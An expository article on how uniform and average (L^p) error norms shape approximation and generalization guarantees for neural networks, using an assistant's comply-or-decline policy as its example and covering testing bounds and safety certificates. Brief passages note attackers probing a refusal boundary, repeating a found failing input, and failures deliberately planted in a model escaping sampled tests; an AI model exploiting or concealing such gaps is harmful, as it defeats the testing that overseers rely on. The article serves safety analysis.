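# Norms in Approximation and Generalization Guarantees, and What They Imply for Rare, Adversarial and Off-Distribution Inputs

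## How to measure the distance between a learned function and its target

A norm assigns a function a single non-negative number as its size, and the norm of the difference between two functions measures how far apart they are. Mathematicians in approximation theory and statistical learning theory use norms to state what a neural network (a layered function with adjustable numerical weights) can represent, and how accurately a training procedure can recover an unknown function from examples. Two norms can give very different numbers for the same pair of functions, so what a "small error" means in practice depends on the norm. The choice of norm matters most for inputs that are rare, chosen by an adversary, or unlike the training data.

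Suppose an office assistant program carries out or declines each request it receives. The target, f\*, is the behaviour its developers consider ideal, with a right response for each request. Training produces the learned function f̂, which the developers hope resembles f\*. Both are policies, meaning functions from what a system has observed to an action or to probabilities over actions. The error function e = f̂ − f\* gives the size and sign of the mistake at each input. The data distribution P describes how often each kind of request appears in the training data. Once the assistant is in use, requests follow a deployment distribution Q, which may differ from P.

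### Uniform error, average error and the norms between them

The uniform error, or sup norm, is the largest absolute error over a stated set of inputs K:

‖e‖<sub>∞</sub> = sup |e(x)| over all x in K

"Sup" (supremum) means the smallest number that no value of |e(x)| exceeds. A uniform error of 0.01 means the learned function is within 0.01 of the target at every input in K, however unlikely that input is.

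The average error, or L2(P) norm, squares the error at each input, takes the mean over P, and then takes the square root:

‖e‖<sub>L2(P)</sub> = ( E<sub>P</sub>[ e(x)² ] )<sup>1/2</sup>

Replacing the 2 by any p ≥ 1 gives the L<sup>p</sup> family:

‖e‖<sub>L<sup>p</sup>(P)</sub> = ( E<sub>P</sub>[ |e(x)|<sup>p</sup> ] )<sup>1/p</sup>

With p = 1 this is the mean absolute error. A larger p gives large errors more weight, and as p goes to infinity the norm of a bounded error approaches the essential supremum, the smallest bound that |e(x)| exceeds only with probability zero. Many papers write L<sup>∞</sup> for the essential supremum and call it the uniform norm, but the two can differ. If P gives zero probability to some region of K, the essential supremum excludes errors there, while the sup over K includes them. *Learning Controlled Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024) gives the usual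 condition under which a bound on the essential supremum is also a uniform bound: the error is continuous and the distribution has full support, meaning that every neighbourhood of every input has positive probability.

### A one-in-a-million error

Let the assistant's policy be a score between 0 and 1, the probability that it carries out request x. Suppose the learned score matches the target exactly, except on a set A of requests that together have probability one in a million under P. On A the target is 0 (always decline) and the learned score is 1 (always carry out). The error is 1 on A and 0 everywhere else, so the uniform error is 1, while the average error is

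√(0.000001 × 1² + 0.999999 × 0²) = 0.001

The other L<sup>p</sup> norms of this error equal 10<sup>−6/p</sup>:

| p | Error of the same policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 0.79 |
| ∞ | 1 |

Every row is correct, and all of them describe the same policy. But different policies can produce the same number. An average error of 0.001 could come from a score that is off by 0.001 on every request, which hardly anybody would notice, or from the policy in the example, which carries out every request in A.

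A small uniform error always forces a small average error. Provided P puts all its probability on K, the proof takes two lines:

e(x)² ≤ ‖e‖<sub>∞</sub>² at every x in K, so E<sub>P</sub>[e(x)²] ≤ ‖e‖<sub>∞</sub>².
Taking square roots, ‖e‖<sub>L2(P)</sub> ≤ ‖e‖<sub>∞</sub>.

The lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Approximation Theory* give the p = 1 version, under the names "average" and "everywhere" approximation. The argument holds for any distribution P, so the same uniform bound also covers the average error under any Q on K. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) use this in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* when they count how many functions it takes to represent a whole class of networks to a given accuracy. A count in the uniform norm applies to perturbed inputs and every shifted distribution, but a count in the L<sup>p</sup>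 norm of one fixed distribution does not directly transfer.

The converse would need some constant C with ‖e‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ C‖e‖<sub>L2(P)</sub> for every possible error. The example requires C to be at least 1,000. If the probability of A shrinks to δ, the average error falls to √δ while the uniform error stays at 1, so C must be at least 1/√δ, which grows without limit as δ approaches 0. Average error alone therefore does not bound the worst error. A bound requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast e can change between neighbouring inputs.

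Real training also produces gaps of this kind, though they are usually less extreme. In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) fitted a network to a wavy function of one variable using 1,000 samples drawn uniformly at random. The mean absolute error was 0.0028 and the uniform error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large.

Average and worst-case loss can move in opposite directions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. They started a simple network with parameters that classified every point correctly, then trained it as usual. The average loss on test points fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and within 1,000 steps a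 search could find misclassified points. The task is artificial, so the experimenters could know that the starting network was perfect.

### What a guarantee has to state

A bound such as "error at most 0.01" is incomplete without a set of inputs, a weighting of those inputs, and an explanation of how to obtain the function.

Aviation engineers have a practice for the first of these. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe how to specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a component must work properly. Their example is a learned component for takeoff, with speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero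 and above. They also point out that heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, and the specified region is too small for those takeoffs. A uniform bound over that region would not cover a cargo plane at Mach 0.45. "Worst case" always means the worst case in K, and it is far from obvious what K should be for a system that reads free text.

The weighting is easier to overlook because the training data usually determines it. In regression with squared loss, the excess risk (how much worse the learned function scores than the best possible one, on average over P) equals the squared L2(P) distance between the two. A theorem about learning with squared loss is therefore a theorem about L2(P) unless stated otherwise, and requests in A have a weight of one in a million. The uniform norm has no weights, so a request that nobody will ever send counts as much as the most common one.

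The last item separates approximation from generalization. An approximation theorem states that a class of functions contains a member close to the target; universal approximation theorems are the famous case. A generalization theorem concerns the function that a learner picks after seeing a finite sample. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, split the excess risk of a trained network into parts that show what lies between the two:

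expected excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error

Approximation error is how far the best network in the class falls short of the target. Statistical error is the expected value of the largest gap, over all networks in the class, between average loss on the sample and average loss under P. Optimization error is the error left when the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to the sample. An existence theorem controls only the approximation error. Enlarging the class tends to reduce approximation error and increase statistical error, a trade-off that *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives for networks with a given number of weights and layers. All three errors are defined by averages over P or over the sample, so making them small guarantees only that the loss is small on average.

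Hutter writes in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* that representation is "necessary but not sufficient for learnability". In the assistant example, suppose a theorem proves that some network in the class has a uniform error below 0.01, and so correctly declines the requests in A. If a developer trains on 10,000 requests from P, there is a 99 per cent chance that the sample contains no member of A. In that case, the network that errs on A fits the sample as well as the network that does not, so the learner has no basis in the data for choosing the correct one. Berner and colleagues prove a much stronger result along these lines, for functions that small networks represent exactly.

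### Rare, adversarial and off-distribution inputs

People who worry about A may have quite different situations in mind. A rare input has a small but positive probability under P and arrives by ordinary chance. An adversarial input arrives because a person or a search algorithm selected it for making the system fail. An off-distribution input comes from a Q under which it is much likelier than under P, or from a region to which P gives no probability at all. These labels can overlap, since the first concerns an input's probability, the second the motive for choosing it, and the third a change of source. For the assistant they lead to very different failure rates:

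| How requests arrive | Share of requests on which the policy errs | Average error over those requests |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, from P | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| From a Q that gives A a probability of 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| From someone who has found a member of A and keeps sending it | all | 1 |

The uniform error is 1 in every row.

A failure can escape testing simply because it is rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a policy that keeps a simulated humanoid standing. Starting postures came from one fixed distribution throughout, and after 300,000 training episodes the policy fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. They then built an adversary that sampled postures from the same distribution, used records of earlier, clumsier versions of the policy to predict which posture was most dangerous, and tried that one. For the median policy,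 it took 33 episodes to produce a fall. Any of these postures could have come up in ordinary testing, so the inputs were rare and adversarial but not off-distribution.

The spheres are a sharper example. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but Gilmer and colleagues found points it misclassified by searching only on the spheres. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

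An attacker, unlike chance, can also find one input that causes a mistake and deliberately send it repeatedly. The last row of the table covers this tactic, which requires only one member of A. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, observes that attackers break both halves of the usual assumption that test inputs are independent and identically distributed, because they can send unusual inputs as well as repeat one mistake.

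Published taxonomies often mix these categories. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) classifies adversarial examples as artificially crafted distribution shift, alongside naturally occurring shift. An attacker's stream of inputs does follow a different distribution from P, but this classification suggests that each input is foreign to the training data, which was not true of the errors on the spheres. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses rare edge cases as part of out-of-distribution generalization. Its example is a child running into the street in a snowstorm while a self-driving car faces a broken traffic light. Whether that scene is rare or off-distribution depends on where the driving data come from. The distinction affects the remedy, because more data from P will eventually include a rare scene but never one to which P gives probability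 zero. In aviation, Kaakai and colleagues reserve "edge case" for inputs on the boundary of the design domain, with exactly one parameter at its extreme valid value, however often they occur.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish two reasons why testing misses failures that later appear in deployment. Deployment queries may come from a different distribution, or they may come from the same distribution but be far more numerous, so that a one-in-a-million query matters in a deployment of a million queries. Protection against one kind of input may not extend to another. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a robustness guarantee may rest on a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do) that natural shift need not satisfy.

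### Policies that produce sequences

So far each input has led to one score, but a language model writes a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and a robot takes one action after another. Each step becomes part of what the policy observes next, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A policy thus defines a probability distribution over whole texts or trajectories, and one can compare two policies by a distance between their distributions, called a sequence-level distance. Even a common request can have a one-in-a-million answer, and an average over sequences gives that answer as little weight as the average error gives A. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour, and they find many queries for which that chance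 is small but not zero, including some that the model refuses most of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the corresponding probability of a harmful answer to any given query.

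## Universal approximation theorems and the norm each one uses

A universal approximation theorem states that neural networks of a given kind can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. The theorems differ in the inputs and target functions they cover and in how they measure closeness.

### The classical theorems

The networks in the classical results have one hidden layer. For an input x with n coordinates, such a network computes

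f̂(x) = c<sub>1</sub>σ(w<sub>1</sub>·x + b<sub>1</sub>) + … + c<sub>r</sub>σ(w<sub>r</sub>·x + b<sub>r</sub>)

Each of the r terms is a neuron, the w, b and c are adjustable weights, and σ, the activation function, is a fixed function of one variable. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that sums of this form can uniformly approximate any continuous function on the unit hypercube, the set of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. His σ could be any continuous sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off on both sides. Hornik (1991) proved the same for every compact set (a closed, bounded region) and every activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant. With its quantifiers in order, the theorem reads:

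For every compact set K, every continuous target f\* on K and every ε > 0, there exist a number r and weights such that |f̂(x) − f\*(x)| < ε at every x in K.

Because the error bound holds at every x in K, the theorem is about uniform error. The network is chosen after the region, the target and the tolerance, so it may depend on all three, and the theorem sets no limit on r.

Many modern networks use the activation ReLU, which is max(0, t). It is unbounded, so Hornik's condition excludes it, but a sharper criterion in Hutter's tutorial includes it: a continuous activation gives a universal approximator exactly when it is not a polynomial. One direction is easy. If σ is a polynomial of degree d, the network is also a polynomial of degree at most d, however many neurons it has. For the other direction, suppose σ is smooth, and choose a point b at which none of its derivatives is zero. Two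 neurons can then imitate the function t:

[σ(b + ht) − σ(b − ht)] / (2hσ′(b)) → t as h → 0

More neurons produce t², t³ and so on from the higher derivatives, and combining these powers gives every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials approximate any continuous function uniformly on an interval, which completes the one-variable case. Because this construction divides by h, its output weights grow without limit as the approximation improves, which the universal approximation theorem does not mention.

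### What the L<sup>p</sup> version gives up

Hornik also proved a theorem for average error, which requires only that the activation be bounded and not constant. For every finite p, every probability distribution P on the whole input space, every target with finite L<sup>p</sup>(P) norm and every ε > 0, some network approximates the target with L<sup>p</sup>(P) error below ε.

This result is more general in several respects. The target and the activation may be discontinuous, and the inputs may range over all of space. Its conclusion is weaker, because it guarantees only that for each P there is a network suited to P. If inputs later follow Q, the theorem guarantees a network suited to Q, but it may be a different one, and the theorem does not bound the original network's error under Q. The uniform theorem gives a single network that works for all distributions on K.

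Even under P, the L<sup>p</sup> theorem allows large mistakes on rare inputs, such as the office assistant's mistakes on the one-in-a-million set A. If A had probability zero, those mistakes would not affect the L<sup>p</sup> error at all, because the elements of an L<sup>p</sup> space are classes of functions that agree except on a set of measure zero (Kratsios, 2020, *The Universal Approximation Property*).

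### Outside the compact set

The uniform theorem gives no information about inputs outside K. Suppose K is the interval from 0 to 1 and a ReLU network approximates the target there to within 0.01. Adding the neuron 1,000 × max(0, x − 1) doesn't change the network's output on K, so the new network is also within 0.01 of the target there. At x = 1.1, the two networks' outputs differ by 100.

Choosing better weights cannot always fix this. A ReLU network with one input is made of finitely many straight pieces, so far enough from zero it follows a straight line, and its distance from the target x² grows without bound. Kratsios describes a modified architecture that can uniformly approximate any continuous function "with non-pathological growth" over the entire input space. For standard feed-forward networks, the guarantees he reviews are uniform only on compact sets.

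How much this matters depends on the inputs. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so all images of a given size fit inside one box, and a theorem about that box covers every such image, however unusual. Texts of unlimited length do not fit inside any one box of fixed dimension, so the transformer theorems below need separate treatment.

### A sharp boundary between complying and refusing

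The uniform theorem requires a continuous target, and a refusal rule may well be discontinuous. Let x, a number between 0 and 1, measure how dangerous a request is. The ideal assistant carries out requests with x < 0.5 and declines the rest, so the target score f\* is 1 for x < 0.5 and 0 for x ≥ 0.5.

A network with a continuous activation is continuous. Let v be its score at x = 0.5. The target there is 0, so the error is |v|. Just below 0.5, the network's score is still close to v but the target is 1, so the error comes arbitrarily close to |1 − v|. These two numbers add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. By the same argument, if a target has a jump, a continuous network's uniform error is at least half the jump's height, no matter how many neurons or how much data it has.

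Average error, unlike uniform error, can be made arbitrarily small here. Two ReLU neurons and a constant can form a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a strip of width w centred on 0.5. If requests are spread evenly over the interval, the root-mean-square error is √(w/12). A strip 0.0012 wide gives an error of 0.01, and narrowing it reduces that error further, but the uniform error stays at 0.5. Cybenko reports that continuous networks can approximate "arbitrary decision regions" arbitrarily well, but that approximation must also allow for exceptions near the boundary.

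The position of the ramp matters more than the average error suggests. If the assistant acts whenever its score exceeds 1/2, a ramp centred on 0.5 gives the correct decision at every x. If the ramp only starts to fall at 0.5, the average error rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and the assistant carries out every request between 0.5 and 0.5006. These are the least dangerous of the forbidden requests, and someone probing for the limit of what the assistant will do would find them first.

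The obstruction can be avoided by leaving a strip of borderline requests out of K, so that permitted and forbidden inputs lie some distance apart. The target is then continuous on K and Cybenko's theorem applies, but the theorem doesn't control the score inside the strip. The obstruction can also be avoided for text of bounded length, because there are only finitely many such texts. If the system represents them as distinct points, any rule for them extends to a continuous function. But if two texts with opposite correct answers have nearly identical representations, the network's score has to change very steeply between them.

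### When a small score error leaves the action unchanged

Suppose the assistant scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. Let every learned score be within ε of its target at a given input, and let the best action a lead every other action b by at least m in the target scores. Then

f̂(a) − f̂(b) ≥ (f\*(a) − ε) − (f\*(b) + ε) ≥ m − 2ε

The learned policy is certain to take the right action if m > 2ε, but it may not if the lead is smaller. For example, if the target scores are 0.51 for declining and 0.49 for carrying out, an error of only 0.02 on each can swap them, and the policy then carries out what it should have declined.

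Whether this matters depends on what the scores mean. By the same calculation, the action taken is never more than 2ε worse than the best one according to the target scores. A mistaken choice between near-equals does little harm if those scores measure how good the result would be, but if they only rank actions, a lead of 0.02 might separate a harmless reply from a disastrous one. A uniform bound on scores therefore gives a uniform bound on actions only if the lead also has a positive lower bound over all of K. Often it has none, because if the scores vary continuously and the best action changes along a path of inputs, the lead must shrink to zero at the point of change.

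A uniform error bound cannot certify a continuous network's decisions all the way up to a sharp boundary, even when the target is always certain, with scores of exactly 0 or 1. If the scores for carrying out and declining are s and 1 − s, the lead is 1 everywhere, and a uniform error below 1/2 would guarantee that every decision matches the target's. But the jump argument shows that a continuous network's uniform error is at least 1/2. The decisions themselves may still be correct, as with the centred ramp.

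### Where the norm changes the theorem: minimum width

The classical theorems allow a hidden layer of any width. More recent work limits the width, meaning the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer, and lets the number of layers grow instead. The smallest width at which these networks are still universal approximators depends on the norm.

Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* that ReLU networks with d<sub>x</sub> input and d<sub>y</sub> output coordinates need a width of exactly max(d<sub>x</sub> + 1, d<sub>y</sub>) for universal approximation in L<sup>p</sup> error over the whole input space. Their norm weights inputs by volume, but the same networks also work when inputs are weighted by any probability distribution P with a bounded density. For one input and two outputs, the minimum width in L<sup>p</sup> is 2, but they proved that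 uniform approximation on the interval from 0 to 1 needs width 3.

Their construction shows where the difference comes from. An encoder rounds each coordinate down to a few binary digits and joins them into one number. With two digits per coordinate, the input (0.8, 0.3) becomes .11 and .01, giving .1101. A memoriser then maps this number to the code for the right output, and a decoder unpacks it. Because everything passes through a single number, the network doesn't have to hold the input and output side by side, which would take d<sub>x</sub> + d<sub>y</sub> neurons.

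However, rounding is discontinuous, and a ReLU network can only approximate it with steep ramps. As the first coordinate rises through 0.75 and the second stays at 0.3, the code climbs from .1001 to .1101 and passes through .1011. That is the code for inputs near (0.5, 0.75), so the memoriser returns the output for those inputs. With more digits, the first coordinate becomes accurate but the second can still be completely wrong. The ramps occupy thin strips of input space, and making them thinner drives the L<sup>p</sup> error to zero without reducing the worst-case error. Park and colleagues confirmed that the discontinuity was the obstacle by adding a second activation that jumps from 0 to 1. The encoder can then round exactly, and width max(d<sub>x</sub> + 1, d<sub>y</sub>) is enough for uniform approximation too.

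Later work studied compact sets of inputs. Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation Using ReLU Networks on Compact Domain*, showed that L<sup>p</sup> approximation on the unit hypercube needs width exactly max(d<sub>x</sub>, d<sub>y</sub>, 2), which can be one less than on the whole space. They also showed that uniform approximation needs width at least d<sub>y</sub> + 1 when d<sub>x</sub> < d<sub>y</sub> ≤ 2d<sub>x</sub>. Rochau, Chan and Gottschalk (2024), in *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width*, showed that uniform approximation needs width at least d<sub>x</sub> + 1 when d<sub>y</sub> ≤ d<sub>x</sub>.

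| Error measure | Inputs | Dimensions | Minimum width for ReLU networks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L<sup>p</sup> | whole space | any | max(d<sub>x</sub> + 1, d<sub>y</sub>) | Park and colleagues |
| L<sup>p</sup> | unit hypercube | any | max(d<sub>x</sub>, d<sub>y</sub>, 2) | Kim and colleagues |
| Uniform | interval from 0 to 1 | d<sub>x</sub> = 1, d<sub>y</sub> = 2 | 3 | Park and colleagues |
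| Uniform | unit hypercube | d<sub>x</sub> < d<sub>y</sub> ≤ 2d<sub>x</sub> | at least d<sub>y</sub> + 1 | Kim and colleagues |
| Uniform | compact sets with non-empty interior | d<sub>x</sub> ≥ d<sub>y</sub> | at least d<sub>x</sub> + 1 | Rochau and colleagues |

For example, with 10 inputs and 20 outputs, a width of 20 is enough for L<sup>p</sup> approximation on the hypercube, but uniform approximation needs a width of at least 21. An extra neuron per layer is easy to add in practice, but the gap matters because it means an L<sup>p</sup> theorem can't be read as a slightly looser version of a uniform one.

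The proof by Rochau and colleagues also relies on the difference between uniform and L<sup>p</sup> approximation. In two or more dimensions, smooth invertible networks can approximate every L<sup>p</sup> function on a compact set, even though continuous one-to-one maps with continuous inverses cannot uniformly approximate every continuous function. A one-to-one map can therefore approximate, in L<sup>p</sup>, a map that sends every input to the same point.

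Researchers have so far extended the exact results mainly for L<sup>p</sup> norms. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the hypercube formula to a large family of activations, including the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the sine.

Approximation in the uniform norm can be easier than in L<sup>p</sup> when the sets of inputs differ. Park and colleagues point out that two-layer ReLU networks are universal in uniform error on a compact set but not in L<sup>p</sup> on the whole space, where the total error must stay finite over an infinite volume.

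### Transformers of a fixed length

Most language models are transformers, which turn a sequence of token vectors into another sequence. Attention layers mix information between positions, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) summarises a theorem by Yun and colleagues (2020) that transformers can approximate sequence-to-sequence functions of compact support, provided the tokens carry information about their positions. Without that information, reordering the input only reorders the output. The theorem measures error in an L<sup>p</sup> norm, which the summary doesn't mention.

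Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures*, proved a more general theorem, also in L<sup>p</sup>, for a compact set of sequences of one fixed length. They require a mild condition on the feed-forward layers, and attention layers that can give distinct representations to tokens in different contexts. Many kinds of attention can do this, including several sparse ones, in which each token attends to only some of the others.

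The L<sup>p</sup> norm in this theorem weights errors by volume in the space of token vectors. A finite vocabulary yields only finitely many texts of a given length, and finitely many points have no volume. The L<sup>p</sup> error can therefore be small even when the error on every text of that length is large. Separate theorems on memorisation deal with finite lists of inputs directly.

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) uses "universal" in an unrelated sense. It shows that one transformer with fixed parameters reproduces any transformer in a given class, at every length, once a suitable embedding encodes which one to reproduce. The match is exact, so no norm is needed, but the theorem covers only targets that are transformers.

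### One transformer for every context length

Theorems for a fixed length allow a different network for each length, whereas a deployed model uses the same weights for short and long inputs. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, proved in September 2026 that, under certain conditions, one causal transformer can serve all lengths. "Causal" means that the output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. For every ε > 0 there is a single set of parameters with

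sup<sub>n</sub> sup<sub>z</sub> max<sub>i</sub> ‖T(z)<sub>i</sub> − F<sub>n</sub>(z)<sub>i</sub>‖ < ε

where T is the transformer, F<sub>n</sub> is the target for sequences of length n, z ranges over the allowed sequences and i over the positions. This is uniform error in three respects at once: length, input and position.

The result depends heavily on conditions on the inputs and targets. A longer sequence must sample the same fixed period more finely, like a day's temperatures recorded every minute instead of every hour. In a sequence of n tokens, token i is at time i/n. A single bound must also limit how far tokens can differ given the time between them. If that bound is the time difference itself, neighbouring tokens in a sequence of 1,000 differ by at most 0.001. The targets must be continuous and causal at each length and must converge, as n grows, to one continuous operation on whole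 paths. A running total divided by n qualifies, since it approaches an integral.

These conditions let the proof use compactness again, because sequences of all lengths, together with the continuous paths they approach, form one compact space. One attention layer is enough. Its heads compute weighted averages that distinguish any two histories, and a feed-forward network then maps those averages to the output.

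The converse also holds: any family of targets that fixed transformers can approximate uniformly over all lengths must settle down in this way. Furuya and colleagues give a simple family that does not. The target is +1 at every position when the length is even and −1 when it is odd. At any one length this is a constant, which a trivial network can produce. But when a fixed transformer receives sequences of zeros, its final output approaches some limit a as the length grows. The targets keep alternating, so the worst error is at least the larger of |a − 1| and |a + 1|, which is never below 1. A transformer that always outputs 0 already achieves an error of 1. This is the jump argument again, with a jump of height 2 that recurs at ever greater lengths. A fixed transformer may well distinguish length 10 from length 11, but it cannot maintain the distinction between even and odd at all lengths.

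The approximation error also depends on how position enters the network. Furuya and colleagues prove that if position affects only the attention scores, the error is at least 1/2 even for a target as simple as i/n, a token's position i divided by the sequence length n. If all the tokens are identical, every weighted average of their vectors is the same, so the network gives the same output at every position, while i/n runs from nearly 0 to 1.

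The condition on neighbouring tokens is doubtful for language models, because adding words to a prompt does not sample a fixed signal more finely, and adjacent words can have very different vectors. Furuya and colleagues measured how the largest change between two tokens shrinks as the tokens get closer together. In recordings of physical quantities, halving the distance reduced the largest change by up to about 24 per cent. In the input embeddings of BigBird, a language model built for long texts, the reduction was under 1 per cent across seven text sources. They do not rule out that another representation of text would meet the condition, but at present the theorem offers little assurance about long prompts.

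The paper also contains a theorem about learning the target from sampled sequences. This theorem bounds the learned transformer's root mean-square error on new sequences from the training distribution, whereas the approximation guarantee is uniform over lengths, inputs and positions.

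## Average error and rare inputs

A bound on root-mean-square error, such as the one Furuya and colleagues prove for their learned transformer, limits how often large mistakes occur on inputs from P. A short calculation gives this limit, which is looser than a reader might expect from a figure like 0.001.

### How many large errors a small average allows

Let ε be the average error and choose a threshold t > 0. The squared error is at least t² wherever |e(x)| ≥ t, and at least 0 everywhere else. Therefore

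ε² = E<sub>P</sub>[e(x)²] ≥ t² × P(|e(x)| ≥ t), which gives P(|e(x)| ≥ t) ≤ ε²/t²

This is Chebyshev's inequality. Suppose again that the office assistant acts when its score exceeds 1/2 and that the target score is always 0 or 1, so a wrong decision requires an error of at least 1/2. With ε = 0.001 and t = 0.5, the bound is 0.000001/0.25, or four wrong decisions per million requests. Language models receive billions of requests a day, and for every billion the bound allows up to 4,000 wrong decisions.

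No better bound is possible from ε alone. A score that is off by 0.5 on a set with probability four in a million, and correct everywhere else, has a root-mean-square error of exactly 0.001. The bound also doesn't determine which requests fail. The 4,000 failures could include every request to wipe a backup drive.

The same argument with p-th powers gives P(|e(x)| ≥ t) ≤ (ε<sub>p</sub>/t)<sup>p</sup>, where ε<sub>p</sub> is the L<sup>p</sup>(P) error. If that error is 0.001 and t is again 0.5, a larger p gives a much tighter bound:

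| Norm in which the error is 0.001 | Largest possible share of wrong decisions | Per billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| L<sup>1</sup> | 2 in 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| L<sup>2</sup> | 4 in a million | 4,000 |
| L<sup>3</sup> | 8 in a billion | 8 |
| L<sup>4</sup> | 1.6 in 100 billion | 0.016 |

Each row assumes more than the one above it. The policy that errs on the one-in-a-million set A has an L<sup>2</sup> error of 0.001 but an L<sup>4</sup> error of 0.032. The L<sup>4</sup> bound is therefore 16 wrong decisions per million, which is worse than the L<sup>2</sup> bound of 4 per million. The true rate is 1 per million. A larger p helps only when someone has shown the error is small in that norm, and training on squared loss does not guarantee this.

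### What a clean test adds

Developers have to estimate ε from a sample, but they can also count failures directly. Suppose they draw n independent requests from P and the assistant handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is r, a clean result has probability (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

r = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean test less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper confidence bound. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, trace bounds from zero failures back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

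After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which at a billion requests a day still allows 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to four in a million takes 750,000 failure-free tests, and lowering it to one failure a day takes 3 billion. Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid fell once in every 110,000 episodes. Ruling out a failure rate that high would take 330,000 episodes without a fall, which is more than the humanoid was trained on.

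Verifying the average error takes even more data. If a test finds no error on n requests, the error could still be 1 on a set of probability 3/n, which would make the average error √(3/n). Without further assumptions, showing that ε is at most 0.001 therefore takes about 3 million requests. Chebyshev's inequality then implies at most four wrong decisions per million, a bound that 750,000 direct tests of the decisions could have established.

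When some tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding exact bound. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to certify control policies because the usual normal approximation is unreliable near zero. If no tests fail, the standard normal interval has zero width, so even ten tests would appear to prove a failure rate of zero. Hoeffding's inequality is valid but loose for rare events. After 10,000 tests with no failures, it gives a 95 per cent bound of 1.2 per cent, forty times the Clopper–Pearson bound.

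The 3/n rule requires independent draws from P, a system that stays fixed throughout the test, and a reliable way to recognise failure. A developer who patches the assistant after a failure and then reruns the same requests no longer meets the first two conditions. Tests on sampled inputs can also miss failures deliberately planted in a model, even if the tester draws as many inputs as is practical.

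### Certificates for whole episodes

The steps within an episode are not independent trials, so recent certificates for control policies use each episode as a single trial. A trial fails if anything goes wrong during the episode.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, show why a step-by-step guarantee is hard to rely on. In their highway simulation, a car overtakes one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. A simple controller that ignored the other cars crashed or left the road in 46 per cent of 50 trials. They added a learned safe policy, which takes over when a learned value function predicts danger. They then measured how far the value function overestimated safety on 10,000 sampled states and set a safety margin to allow for that error.

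The margin should contain the error at each step with a stated probability, but it also affects when the safe policy takes over, and therefore which states the car visits. With a wide margin, the safe policy takes over far from danger, in situations that were rare in its training. At one setting, the best of five separately trained models failed in 2 per cent of trials, and the worst, which also had the widest margin, failed in 22 per cent.

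Their second stage avoids this problem by testing the final policy itself. They run it from N independent starting states, drawn from the distribution the car will meet in use, and count the k episodes that fail. The next episode is then safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). This bound averages over all the test sets they might have drawn. Given the set they drew, they describe the policy's safety probability by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. If k = 0, its fifth percentile is 0.05<sup>1/N</sup>, which is the 3/n rule again. For 50 episodes without a failure, the bound is 98 per cent and the fifth percentile is about 94 per cent. With two failures in 50, they fall to 94 and 88 per cent.

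The gap between the two figures is larger in small tests. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) certifies a policy from 19 fresh episodes. It scores each episode by its worst moment. A twentieth episode is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it scores worse than all the others with probability at most 1/20. But 19 episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and someone about to run the policy thousands of times needs that second figure.

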